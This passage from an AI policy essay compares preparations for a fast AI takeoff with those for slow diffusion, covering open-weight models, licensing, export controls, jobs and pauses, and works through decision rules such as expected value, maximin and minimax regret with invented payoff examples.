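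They also think restrictions make society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a government has relied on keeping a model secret, it may have few other defences when someone steals the model. Restrictions can also slow safety research, because only employees of a few companies could study the best models closely.

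The practical objection is weaker in a fast takeoff. Suppose restrictions delayed the spread of a dangerous ability by 18 months. That would be a small gain for a policy with serious drawbacks if society needs decades to adapt, but it could cover the most dangerous period if AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say nonproliferation would seem appealing, and possibly even necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, because governments could then monitor the handful of organisations that controlled it.

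Preparations conflict most over open-weight models. If diffusion is slow, these models let small firms compete, give researchers something to study and keep defenders from depending on one company, but in a fast takeoff they might permanently spread dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course is also weakest here, because a government can't recall models that have already been published.

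A narrower rule could reduce the conflict. Developers could publish a model freely unless testing showed that it added substantially to the danger already posed by other models and by information online. Researchers call this added danger *marginal risk*. The rule would leave most models open if diffusion is slow and still restrict the most dangerous ones in a takeoff. But it depends on tests that can find dangerous abilities before release, so a government would need to build its testing capacity first.

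Licensing also raises a question of legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this was why many scholars opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, whose justification they found unconvincing and which they saw as government overreach. A supporter of licensing could reply that states already license people to handle explosives without waiting for an accident. That comparison helps only if the danger from AI is well enough established, which the two camps dispute.

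Concentrating AI development among a few secure developers is risky even in a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to seize power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members expect fast progress, proposed spreading power across more companies and countries. So people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect slow diffusion are closer on this than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A government could require every frontier developer to meet security and testing standards without limiting their number. The standards would still cost small firms proportionally more, but this is a milder problem than a state-approved monopoly.

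Export controls are meant to keep other countries from building or running powerful AI. In a takeoff, they could preserve the leading country's advantage, which would let its companies delay a risky release without falling behind. They could also encourage rivals to cut corners to catch up. If diffusion is slow, a lead in frontier models matters less, and denying chips to a rival does nothing to help a country's own factories and hospitals use AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this strongly affects their growth and power.

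### Adoption and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments will have to work to get the benefits of AI. They recommend investing in *complements*, which become more valuable as automation spreads. Examples are staff training, digital records, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. Private firms tend to spend too little on some of these because others share the gains.

Clear rules can also encourage adoption. In 2000, a US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots grew rapidly. Badly drawn rules can slow adoption. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, software that reads scanned forms may face the same requirements as software that decides claims.

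The AI Futures Project doubts that adoption needs much help. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that employees can adopt AI without waiting for their institution's approval, so a hospital adoption programme might do more good by making existing use safer than by encouraging doctors to start. Like the user counts for ChatGPT, though, the figures don't show that hospitals or courts have reorganised their work.

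Subsidised AI adoption has mixed effects in a takeoff. It helps if a water company uses AI to find weaknesses in its own software, and it gives officials practice with the technology. It does harm if the company lets an AI system run its pumps before anyone can tell whether the system is safe. Even a better electricity grid affects a takeoff, because it also helps AI companies train larger models. The joint article in Asterisk opposes giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, and making that a condition of subsidies seems sensible whether takeoff is fast or diffusion is slow.

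Governments can also adopt AI badly. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently because nobody had tested it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about excessive caution as well. If governments offer no reliable AI help with tax and welfare rules, people will ask commercial chatbots, which are less accountable.

Whether retraining works depends on how long the new job lasts. Suppose a translator spends two years learning to be a paralegal. Under slow diffusion, she might work as one for 20 years. If AI can do most paralegal work within three years, she gets little from the course. According to the joint article, people who lose one task to AI before strong AGI arrives can probably switch to another. Strong AGI would make the problem general because it would be better than people at switching too, so it could learn the new work before they did.

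Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would normally base workforce policy on observed job losses and changes in wages and productivity, an approach that assumes disruption unfolds over years. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough for retraining to help. Income support would still work because it replaces lost earnings even when there is no new job to train for.

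Income support has to exist before people need it. Sarma and colleagues point out that it takes years of legislative and administrative work to fund better unemployment insurance and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Governments therefore need to build the system early, even if they wait for evidence before spending heavily on it. Building it early also helps politically, because voters are more likely to support AI investment if they trust the government to manage the disruption.

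The right tax policy depends on how many people lose work. If diffusion is slow, modest compensation may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism, which AI has harmed. In a takeoff, governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people claimed support, so they would need to raise more from profits or capital. But a heavy tax on AI today would discourage adoption if diffusion is slow. A reasonable middle course is to design the tax now, keep the rate low and agree in advance what evidence would justify raising it.

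### Slowing or pausing development

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, the authors think people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a mutually verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. They spend the next decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping their decisions reversible. AI still transforms the economy, with "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

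In a takeoff, such a deal would give people more time to prepare. Laws, safety research and biological defences that take five years to develop are useless if the critical period lasts one, but a slowdown could allow them to be ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the problems of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, because some will arise, and some chances to solve them will disappear, before those systems can help. A delay would give people longer to work on those problems themselves.

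A slowdown by only one country or company might hand the lead to someone less careful, so the plan depends on verifying that others slow down too. Export controls could increase distrust and make the necessary cooperation harder, although a government could also offer to relax them as part of a deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement also apply here. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres, and a project would be easier to hide.

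If diffusion is slow, the harm from banning superintelligence until 2040 is hard to judge. If nobody could have built it by then anyway, the ban would forbid something impossible. Firms could also continue to adopt existing AI. If adoption is already far behind what AI can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a pause in frontier research would take some time to reduce the benefits people get.

In practice, a ban on superintelligence would have to cover research that *might* lead to it, including work that could make ordinary products more reliable. It would also give governments extensive powers over computing, which they might keep or misuse. Defenders could lose access to better tools while criminals and hostile states ignored the rules. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Most of these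 harms would come from enforcement, so the harm from a slowdown would depend heavily on how intrusive the inspections were.

### Whether under-preparing costs more

People who favour planning for a fast takeoff often argue that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will apparently have lost little, because their early investments in testing, monitoring and skilled staff are useful anyway.

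Spending money on a speculative danger leaves less for present problems. Poorly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and may prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and appear slowly, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. The argument from asymmetry can also be used to justify almost any precaution, since a large enough catastrophe outweighs every ordinary harm.

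*AI is Not Normal Technology* relies on this kind of reasoning when it says that the possible impact dwarfs the probability.

The AI Futures Project makes the point more carefully. It objects to treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety, though it doesn't claim that every feared disaster happens. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required assumptions that nobody had yet proved.

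People who disagree about how much harm over-preparing does mostly have different policies in mind. Those who think it does little tend to mention testing and skilled staff, while those who think it does a lot tend to mention licensing and restrictions on open models. Both can be right, since training model testers too early for a takeoff wastes some money, while granting a monopoly too early could do lasting damage. A government therefore has to judge separately for each policy whether preparing too early would do less harm than preparing too late.

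Sarma and colleagues sort policies in roughly this way. They separate no-regret measures from scenario-specific ones, such as a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that powerful AI isn't close. They then suggest a different approach for each area of policy:

- Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to what AI systems can do, even before their release.
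- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue steadily, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Economic policy should respond to observed effects, with the means of responding built in advance.

Sarma and colleagues' advice on research assumes that American leadership in AI is a goal. On that assumption, steady investment makes sense in every future. But someone who fears a takeoff could object that public money for frontier computing would hasten it. The same person might support funding for safety research or AI training for nurses, so "innovation" is too broad a category to count as no-regret.

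Strategists also disagree about which future should set a country's priorities. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that plans for difficult scenarios often produce tools that help in easier ones. This is true of emergency communications and model testing, but not of restrictions that leave a country with less competition and weaker defences if the difficult scenario never comes.

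In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns against concentrating on who builds advanced AI first. He adopts Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop the technology and a marathon to spread it and benefit from it. Jackson expects regular accidents during the marathon because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

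An invented example shows how a country that gets advanced AI later could still come out ahead. Country A gets it first and gains 100 points a year, but loses 40 to accidents and disruption. Country B starts two years later and gains the same 100, but loses only 10. Six years after A starts, each has accumulated 360 points, and from then on B is ahead. Jackson therefore sees resilience as a source of national advantage as well as a safety measure.

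The argument for resilience covers a wide range of futures between extreme abundance and extinction, but it assumes that countries will compete over a long period. If the first country to develop advanced AI could use a two-year lead to dominate the others, they might never get the chance to catch up. Resilience is therefore a good hedge against frequent accidents and uneven adoption, but a much poorer one against a takeoff that gives the leader a decisive advantage.

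Predd, Baker and colleagues try to combine the two concerns in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026). They argue that people need institutions that let them live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and that building these institutions requires enough stability between rival powers. On this view, a country that puts everything into the race risks the stability it needs to benefit from winning. Focusing only on domestic adoption is also risky, because the country would be relying on peace without doing much to secure it.

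## Rules for choosing between one forecast and several

When a policy helps in one future and does harm in another, a government has to decide how much harm to accept in one for the benefit in the other. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this, only some of which require a probability for each future. Applying different rules to the same facts can lead to different policies.

Suppose a government is choosing between three programmes. Takeoff preparation pays for a testing laboratory and emergency powers. The diffusion push helps hospitals and firms adopt existing AI, and the mixed programme does some of each. The scores below are invented. They cover everything the government cares about, and 20 extra points are worth the same whether a country starts at 0 or 60.

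| Programme | Payoff in a takeoff | Payoff in slow diffusion | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff preparation | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Diffusion push | 0 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Mixed programme | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

### Four rules applied to one choice

*Expected value* weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the probability of a takeoff and *V* is a policy's payoff, the government chooses the policy with the highest value of

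*p* × *V*(takeoff) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(slow diffusion).

This comes to 20 + 40*p* for takeoff preparation, 80 − 80*p* for the diffusion push and 60 − 20*p* for the mixed programme. The diffusion push is best if *p* is below 1/3, the mixed programme between 1/3 and 2/3, and takeoff preparation above 2/3.

Planning for the most likely future is a different rule, though people often confuse the two. It ignores less likely outcomes, so a household that followed it would never buy fire insurance. At *p* = 0.4, slow diffusion is more likely, so a government following this rule would choose the diffusion push, which has an expected score of 48 points, compared with 52 for the mixed programme.

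Which future is most likely also depends on how officials divide up the possibilities. If they split slow diffusion into three versions with a 20% chance each, a takeoff at 40% becomes the most likely single future, although nobody has learned anything. The split doesn't change expected value, which adds up all the versions.

Expected value already accounts for unlikely futures, so a government using it doesn't need a separate argument for hedging, and sometimes it shouldn't hedge at all. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. Rapid progress isn't the same event as a takeoff, but if *p* were 0.14, the diffusion push would have a higher expected value than the mixed programme (68.8 versus 57.2).

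Often there is no agreed *p*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that researchers reach by starting from different assumptions. When several theories fit the data, researchers commonly choose one, perhaps the simplest. Manski sees no reason to think this leads to better decisions, and would rather they reported the whole range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow. A government given such a range needs a rule that does not depend on a single probability.

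*Maximin* is the most cautious such rule. The government finds each policy's worst payoff and chooses the policy whose worst payoff is highest:

choose the policy with the largest minimum of *V* across all futures.

In the example, maximin picks the mixed programme, which never scores below 40. But maximin can give strange answers when one future is terrible whatever the government does, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains. Suppose officials add a future in which AI causes a disaster that none of the programmes can prevent. In that future, takeoff preparation scores −95, the mixed programme −96 and the diffusion push −97. Maximin now favours takeoff preparation because of that one-point lead, and the large differences in the other two futures don't affect the choice. Evidence may not help either. According to *Econometrics For Decision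 Making* (2019), maximin's choice in a medical trial doesn't depend on the results.

*Minimax regret* avoids the problem of the hopeless future. The government works out each policy's regret in each future and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose the policy with the smallest maximum of (best *V* in that future − the policy's *V*).

The mixed programme again ranks first, because it falls 20 points short of the best policy in either future, while each of the other programmes can fall 60 short. Adding the unavoidable disaster does not change this result, since the regrets in that future are only 0, 1 and 2.

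Anderson and Zachary compared the two cautious rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost, which is maximin applied to costs, led to an average cost of 0.3429, and minimax regret led to 0.3286. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so using minimax regret without knowing the odds added only about 1%. However, costs drawn this way include no catastrophes, and real policy options are rarely so evenly matched.

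*Satisficing* means setting a standard that is good enough and choosing the policy that meets it in the most futures. If there are *N* futures and the standard is *t*, the government chooses the policy with the highest value of

(number of futures in which *V* is at least *t*) ÷ *N*.

Choosing the programme that does well enough in the most futures makes more sense with many futures than with two, and some computer-based methods for testing policies are based on this rule. For example, eleven futures could run in equal steps from pure slow diffusion to a full takeoff, with each programme's score changing evenly along the way. If 50 points is good enough, the mixed programme passes in six futures, the diffusion push in four and takeoff preparation in three. If the standard is 65, only the diffusion push passes, and only in two futures.

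The count also depends on which futures officials include. If they added four more versions of a full takeoff and kept the standard at 50, takeoff preparation would pass in seven futures and the mixed programme would still pass in six. Counting gives each future equal weight, so officials come close to assuming that all the futures are equally likely, even if they never assign probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is a form of satisficing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask policymakers to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The minimum standard is therefore zero net benefit. All three invented programmes meet it, so the test can rule out bad policies but may still leave a government with several to choose from.

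### When half-measures fail

The mixed programme does well because it keeps two thirds of the best possible payoff in a takeoff and three quarters in slow diffusion. Many policies would not keep that much of their benefit if they were only partly carried out. A laboratory with half the staff it needs may be unable to test any frontier model properly. A ban on open-weight models that covers half the developers still hurts firms and researchers, while criminals download models from the other half.

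Suppose that half-measures fail and the mixed programme yields only 20 points in a takeoff and 30 in slow diffusion. Its expected value is 30 − 10*p*, which is at most 30. Whatever *p* is, one of the other two programmes has an expected value of at least 40. The mixed programme also does worse than choosing between those two by coin toss, which would average 30 points in a takeoff and 50 in slow diffusion.

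Minimax regret still favours the failed hedge. Its regrets are 40 and 50, and the largest regret for each of the other policies is 60. The rule compares only largest regrets, so it can favour a policy that is fairly wrong in both futures over one that is very wrong in a single future. Maximin isn't much better, since the failed hedge ties with takeoff preparation at a worst-case value of 20.

The result changes if the coin toss is also an option. Minimax regret would then favour the coin, because its average regret is 30 in either future. Randomising can be practical in medicine, where a health service can treat some patients and not others, so its result across all of them is close to the average. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that when the data can't show whether a treatment helps or harms, randomising balances the worst-case regret of the two possible mistakes.

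A country gets only one result, so tossing the coin could leave it with the diffusion push in a takeoff and a score of 0, whereas the failed hedge guarantees at least 20. The scores are supposed to include how bad each outcome is, so this guarantee isn't an extra reason to choose the hedge, as it might be if the scores measured money. If the outcome scored 0 is much worse than its score suggests, officials should lower the score. Several allied countries could perhaps get close to the coin toss's average score by committing to different programmes and sharing what they build. This might work for a testing laboratory but is unlikely to work for emergency powers.

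Comparing a proposed compromise with the coin toss is a useful check, even though no cabinet is likely to choose AI policy that way. With the payoffs used here, a mixed programme can have the highest expected value for some *p* only if its two scores add up to more than 80, the sum of the coin toss's two averages. The original mixed programme scored 100 in total, and the failed one scored 50.

Hedging across forecasts makes sense when a partial effort brings most of the benefit in each future and no future is much more likely than the others. Incident reporting is a good candidate, because even a modest system can collect useful reports. Committing to one forecast makes more sense when a programme does little until it reaches a certain size. A government that still wants to hedge can often limit what the programme covers instead of understaffing it, for instance by building a fully staffed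 laboratory that tests only for biological dangers. These comparisons assume that the government decides once and can't adjust later.

### Whether the odds of catastrophe mean anything

Expected value is the only one of the four rules that needs a number for *p*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use probability estimates of human extinction caused by AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

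The usual way to estimate a probability is to look at similar past events. Car insurers have records of many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, and AI's economic effects to those of the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

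A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a reliable model, as is possible for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

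That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held nearly four years ago in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The upper quarter of AI experts gave at least 12%, and the lower quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A good track record wouldn't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better. The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a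 reason to give a higher probability.

Bayesians, who treat a probability as the strength of someone's belief, reply that a government can't avoid having one. If it chooses the diffusion push over the original mixed programme, it is acting as though *p* were below 1/3, even if nobody writes the number down. As Anderson and Zachary explain, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain reasonable-looking principles must act as if they had probabilities and were maximising expected value. On this view, it is better to state the number, because other people can then challenge it and see when it changes.

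Savage's theorem doesn't settle the argument. His version assumes an infinite set of scenarios, and several later versions assume the decision-maker has preferences about lotteries between policies. Jörg Stoye has since given a different list of eight principles that lead to minimax regret. Savage's theorem also shows only that a consistent government acts as if *p* had some value, which could still be a guess.

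The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They object that estimates of extinction risk are too poorly supported to justify laws that restrict people's freedom. One reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

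A government can also use a range of probabilities. Under a rule Anderson and Zachary describe, planners find each policy's worst expected result across all the probabilities they consider possible, then choose the policy whose worst result is best. If ministers agreed only that *p* was between 0.1 and 0.3, the diffusion push would have a worst expected payoff of 56 and the original mixed programme 54, so they would choose the push. If the range went up to 0.5, the figures would be 40 and 50, and they would choose the mixed programme. For ordinary stakes, rough probabilities are often good enough. Here, ministers could disagree a good deal about *p* and still choose the push, provided they all put it below 1/3.

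### Small chances of enormous losses

Rough estimates are much less useful when one outcome is extremely bad. Suppose that in a takeoff the diffusion push scores −10,000 instead of 0, because an unprepared country suffers a catastrophe, while the original mixed programme still scores 40. The government should then hedge if *p* is above about one in 500. If the catastrophe scores −1,000,000, it should hedge if *p* is above one in 50,000. The 80 points the push would earn under slow diffusion then barely matter.

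If *p* were the chance of a catastrophe on this scale, the 0.2% threshold would lie within the range that superforecasters gave for extinction. Their median estimate of 0.38% would favour hedging, but the lowest quarter of their estimates would not. The decision would depend on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can check.

Letting a small chance of extinction decide AI policy has been compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority at any probability above zero. Counting only people alive today doesn't remove the difficulty, since a 1% chance of billions of deaths could still justify stopping AI development altogether.

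But a large possible loss doesn't by itself justify a policy. The government also needs to know how much the policy would change the chance of that loss. Suppose a licensing law lowered the chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000,000 points by one in 10,000. It would gain 100 points, more than any programme in the original example earned. If the law raised the chance by the same amount, it would lose 100 points. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions like this might well make a catastrophe more likely. When people disagree about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, multiplying its effect by a very large loss widens the gap between their estimates but doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

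Some unlikely disasters are still worth preparing for. Spending on asteroid defence makes sense because astronomers can estimate the risk and know roughly what deflecting an asteroid would achieve. The argument for preparing against an AI catastrophe is strongest for measures whose effect is similarly clear, such as testing before a model's release whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

Abandoning probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Under minimax regret, if the diffusion push scores −10,000 in a takeoff, its regret there is 10,060 whether the chance of a takeoff is one in three or one in a billion. To keep very unlikely disasters from determining the choice, planners must leave them off the list of scenarios, which still requires judging how likely they are.

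### Choosing the scenarios and the options

Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use these cautious rules may replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Suppose officials in the original example add a more severe takeoff, in which takeoff preparation scores 100, the mixed programme 25 and the diffusion push 0. The mixed programme's largest regret rises from 20 to 75, so takeoff preparation, whose largest regret is still 60, becomes the best choice, even though nobody has claimed that a severe takeoff is likely. An official worried about the abuse of emergency powers could add a different scenario that shifts the choice away from takeoff preparation.

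Writing more scenarios doesn't necessarily reduce this dependence. If planners have to set *n* quantities that can each vary smoothly, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A minister deciding only what share of a budget should go to takeoff preparation is setting one quantity, so even if officials wrote 50 scenarios for her, at most two would determine the result.

Climate researchers can limit this discretion by using models that other people have published. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 structures for climate-economy models. The researchers averaged over uncertain quantities within each structure, but they couldn't agree on probabilities for the structures themselves, so they used minimax regret to compare policies across them. Guarding against model error required faster emissions cuts, so a robust policy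 isn't always a moderate one.

AI planners have much less to draw on. Sarma and colleagues point out that few independent models forecast AI progress from computing power, that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential ones, and that other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results. So a hundred AI scenarios could easily rest on the same few assumptions.

Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on options the government rejects. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 110 in a takeoff and 0 in slow diffusion. Its largest regret is 80, so the government rejects it. But it raises the best possible score in a takeoff from 60 to 110, which increases the mixed programme's largest regret to 70. The government now chooses takeoff preparation, whose largest regret is 60. A lobbyist could therefore influence the decision by proposing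 an extreme option, even if it is rejected. Expected value and maximin don't have this weakness.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that it isn't a good reason to reject minimax regret, because when the rule picks a single option, no other available option is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. That is also true of the failed hedge, as long as the coin toss isn't on the list of options. The guarantee covers only the options on the list, so it is weaker when the list is short.

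A sensible precaution is to remove each scenario and each rejected option in turn and see whether the recommendation changes. If removing a scenario changes it, ministers can argue about that scenario directly. Anderson and Zachary also describe a way to keep extreme scenarios without letting them determine the recommendation. Planners build them around a few core scenarios and require each extreme scenario to be less likely than its core. This requires a judgement about probability, but a much easier one than choosing an exact figure.

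### Policies that change the odds

So far, we have assumed that *p* is the same whatever the government does. Anderson and Zachary assume this too, but acknowledge that some decisions make their own success more likely. For example, British homes might switch from gas to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps, depending partly on which the government supports. A planner who assumes that her decision won't affect which one homes switch to may be ignoring its main effect.

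AI policy could raise or lower the chance of a takeoff, *p*. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 before the government acts and that the original mixed programme leaves it there. On the usual calculation, the diffusion push is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 56 points compared with 54 for the mixed programme. If the push drew engineers and computing power away from frontier research and lowered *p* to 0.2, its expected payoff would rise to 64. But if revenue from widespread adoption paid for more chips and raised *p* to 0.5, its expected payoff would fall to 40.

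In that last case, no single forecast can guide the government well, because each one leads to the policy that makes it wrong. If forecasters say 0.3, the government chooses the diffusion push, and the chance rises to 0.5. If they then say 0.5, it chooses the mixed programme, and the chance falls back to 0.3. Asking for a separate forecast for each policy solves this problem. With forecasts of 0.5 for the push and 0.3 for the mixed programme, the government can see that the mixed programme is better, by 54 points to 40.

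Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind. They note that a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They suggest asking how AI progress would vary with investment levels or diplomatic choices.

Forecasts can be misleading when they already include a government's response. Another reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* used the example of an asteroid. If people would almost certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of a disastrous impact is close to zero, but people still need to prepare to deflect one. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low estimate of AI risk because they expect strict regulation, in which case a minister would be wrong to cite the estimate as a reason not to regulate.

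Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids without human action, then account for what people might do. The reader doubted that this was possible with AI. AI poses no risk unless people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. It is unclear what a future in which nobody reduces the risk would look like, so two forecasters asked what would happen "without new policy" may imagine quite different worlds.

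Published forecasts can also change what happens, as Moore's Law did in the chip industry. A shared forecast for AI might help safety researchers and regulators prepare for the same date. It might also convince rival companies or countries that they are in a race and need to speed up. A government that publishes its reasons for preparing for takeoff would have to consider both effects, and forecasters have little past experience to help them judge which would be larger.

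## Acting now, waiting, or paying to keep options open

The comparisons so far assume that a government decides only once. Often it can wait and decide after learning more, or spend a little now to make a later decision easier. How much these options help depends on what the government would learn by waiting and what it couldn't undo.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and building on it, when building can't be undone. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the area's value, a small expected benefit isn't enough reason to build now, because waiting lets them use what they learn to decide whether to build later. This is true even for people who don't mind risk.

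Open-weight models raise the same problem, since nobody can recall them once they are published. In an invented example, publishing a model brings 10 points of benefit in the first year. After that, it brings another 60 points if the model proves safe, or does 80 points of harm if the model proves dangerous. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and they will know by the end of the first year.

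- Publishing now is worth 10 + (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 80) = 28 points.
- Waiting a year and publishing only if the model is safe is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 points.

A government that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish, because publishing now is worth 28 points and never publishing is worth 0. Waiting is better than either because it gives up 10 points to avoid an expected loss of 24, and those 24 points are the option value.

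The answer changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Releasing it at once is then worth 10 + 42 = 52 points, because officials can still act on what they learn. The answer also changes if nobody can discover the danger without releasing the model. After waiting a year, officials would then face the same gamble, but it would be worth only 18 points. Economists who model AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether a release can be reversed and whether the danger can be discovered without one.

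### Slow adoption while harms come to light

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it can switch back, but others can't. For example, schools might find that language models harm learning and be unable to get rid of them.

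In the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain from adopting > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. *L* is the present value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 10% a year, ten years without one lower *μ* to about 8%. More sectors then pass the test, beginning with those where the harm would be smallest. The best path therefore usually starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

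Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the losses in a sector that is stuck with it grow as the technology improves. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 point a year is equivalent to losing 33 points today if it grows by 2% a year, and 100 points if it grows by 4%. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. Early on, faster improvement can instead favor faster adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

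In this model, unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A different tax for each sector would correct this. If that is impractical, the government can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The model doesn't show that a government expecting a takeoff should slow adoption everywhere. It requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the future benefits add up to infinity. A takeoff could easily break that condition. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that their way of subtracting damage from output may not suit existential risks. And slower adoption in hospitals wouldn't directly stop an AI company from automating its own research.

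### When delay also delays knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms at the same speed however many firms use the technology, reasoning that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the optimal rate of adoption depends on it. In his own two-period model, people discover harms through use. If 40% of the economy adopts a harmful system in the first period, there is a 40% chance that the government finds out about the harm before the second.

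Suppose that full adoption brings 10 points per period but causes 30 points of damage if the system is harmful, and that a point in the second period is worth 0.9 of a point in the first. With a 40% chance of harm, the expected value of the first period alone is 10 − 12 = −2. But full adoption shows whether the system is harmful, so the government can then stop if it is and continue if it isn't. The 60% chance of continuing safely adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 points, which makes the trial worth 3.4 overall. A government that refused to adopt would score 0 and wouldn't learn whether the system is harmful.

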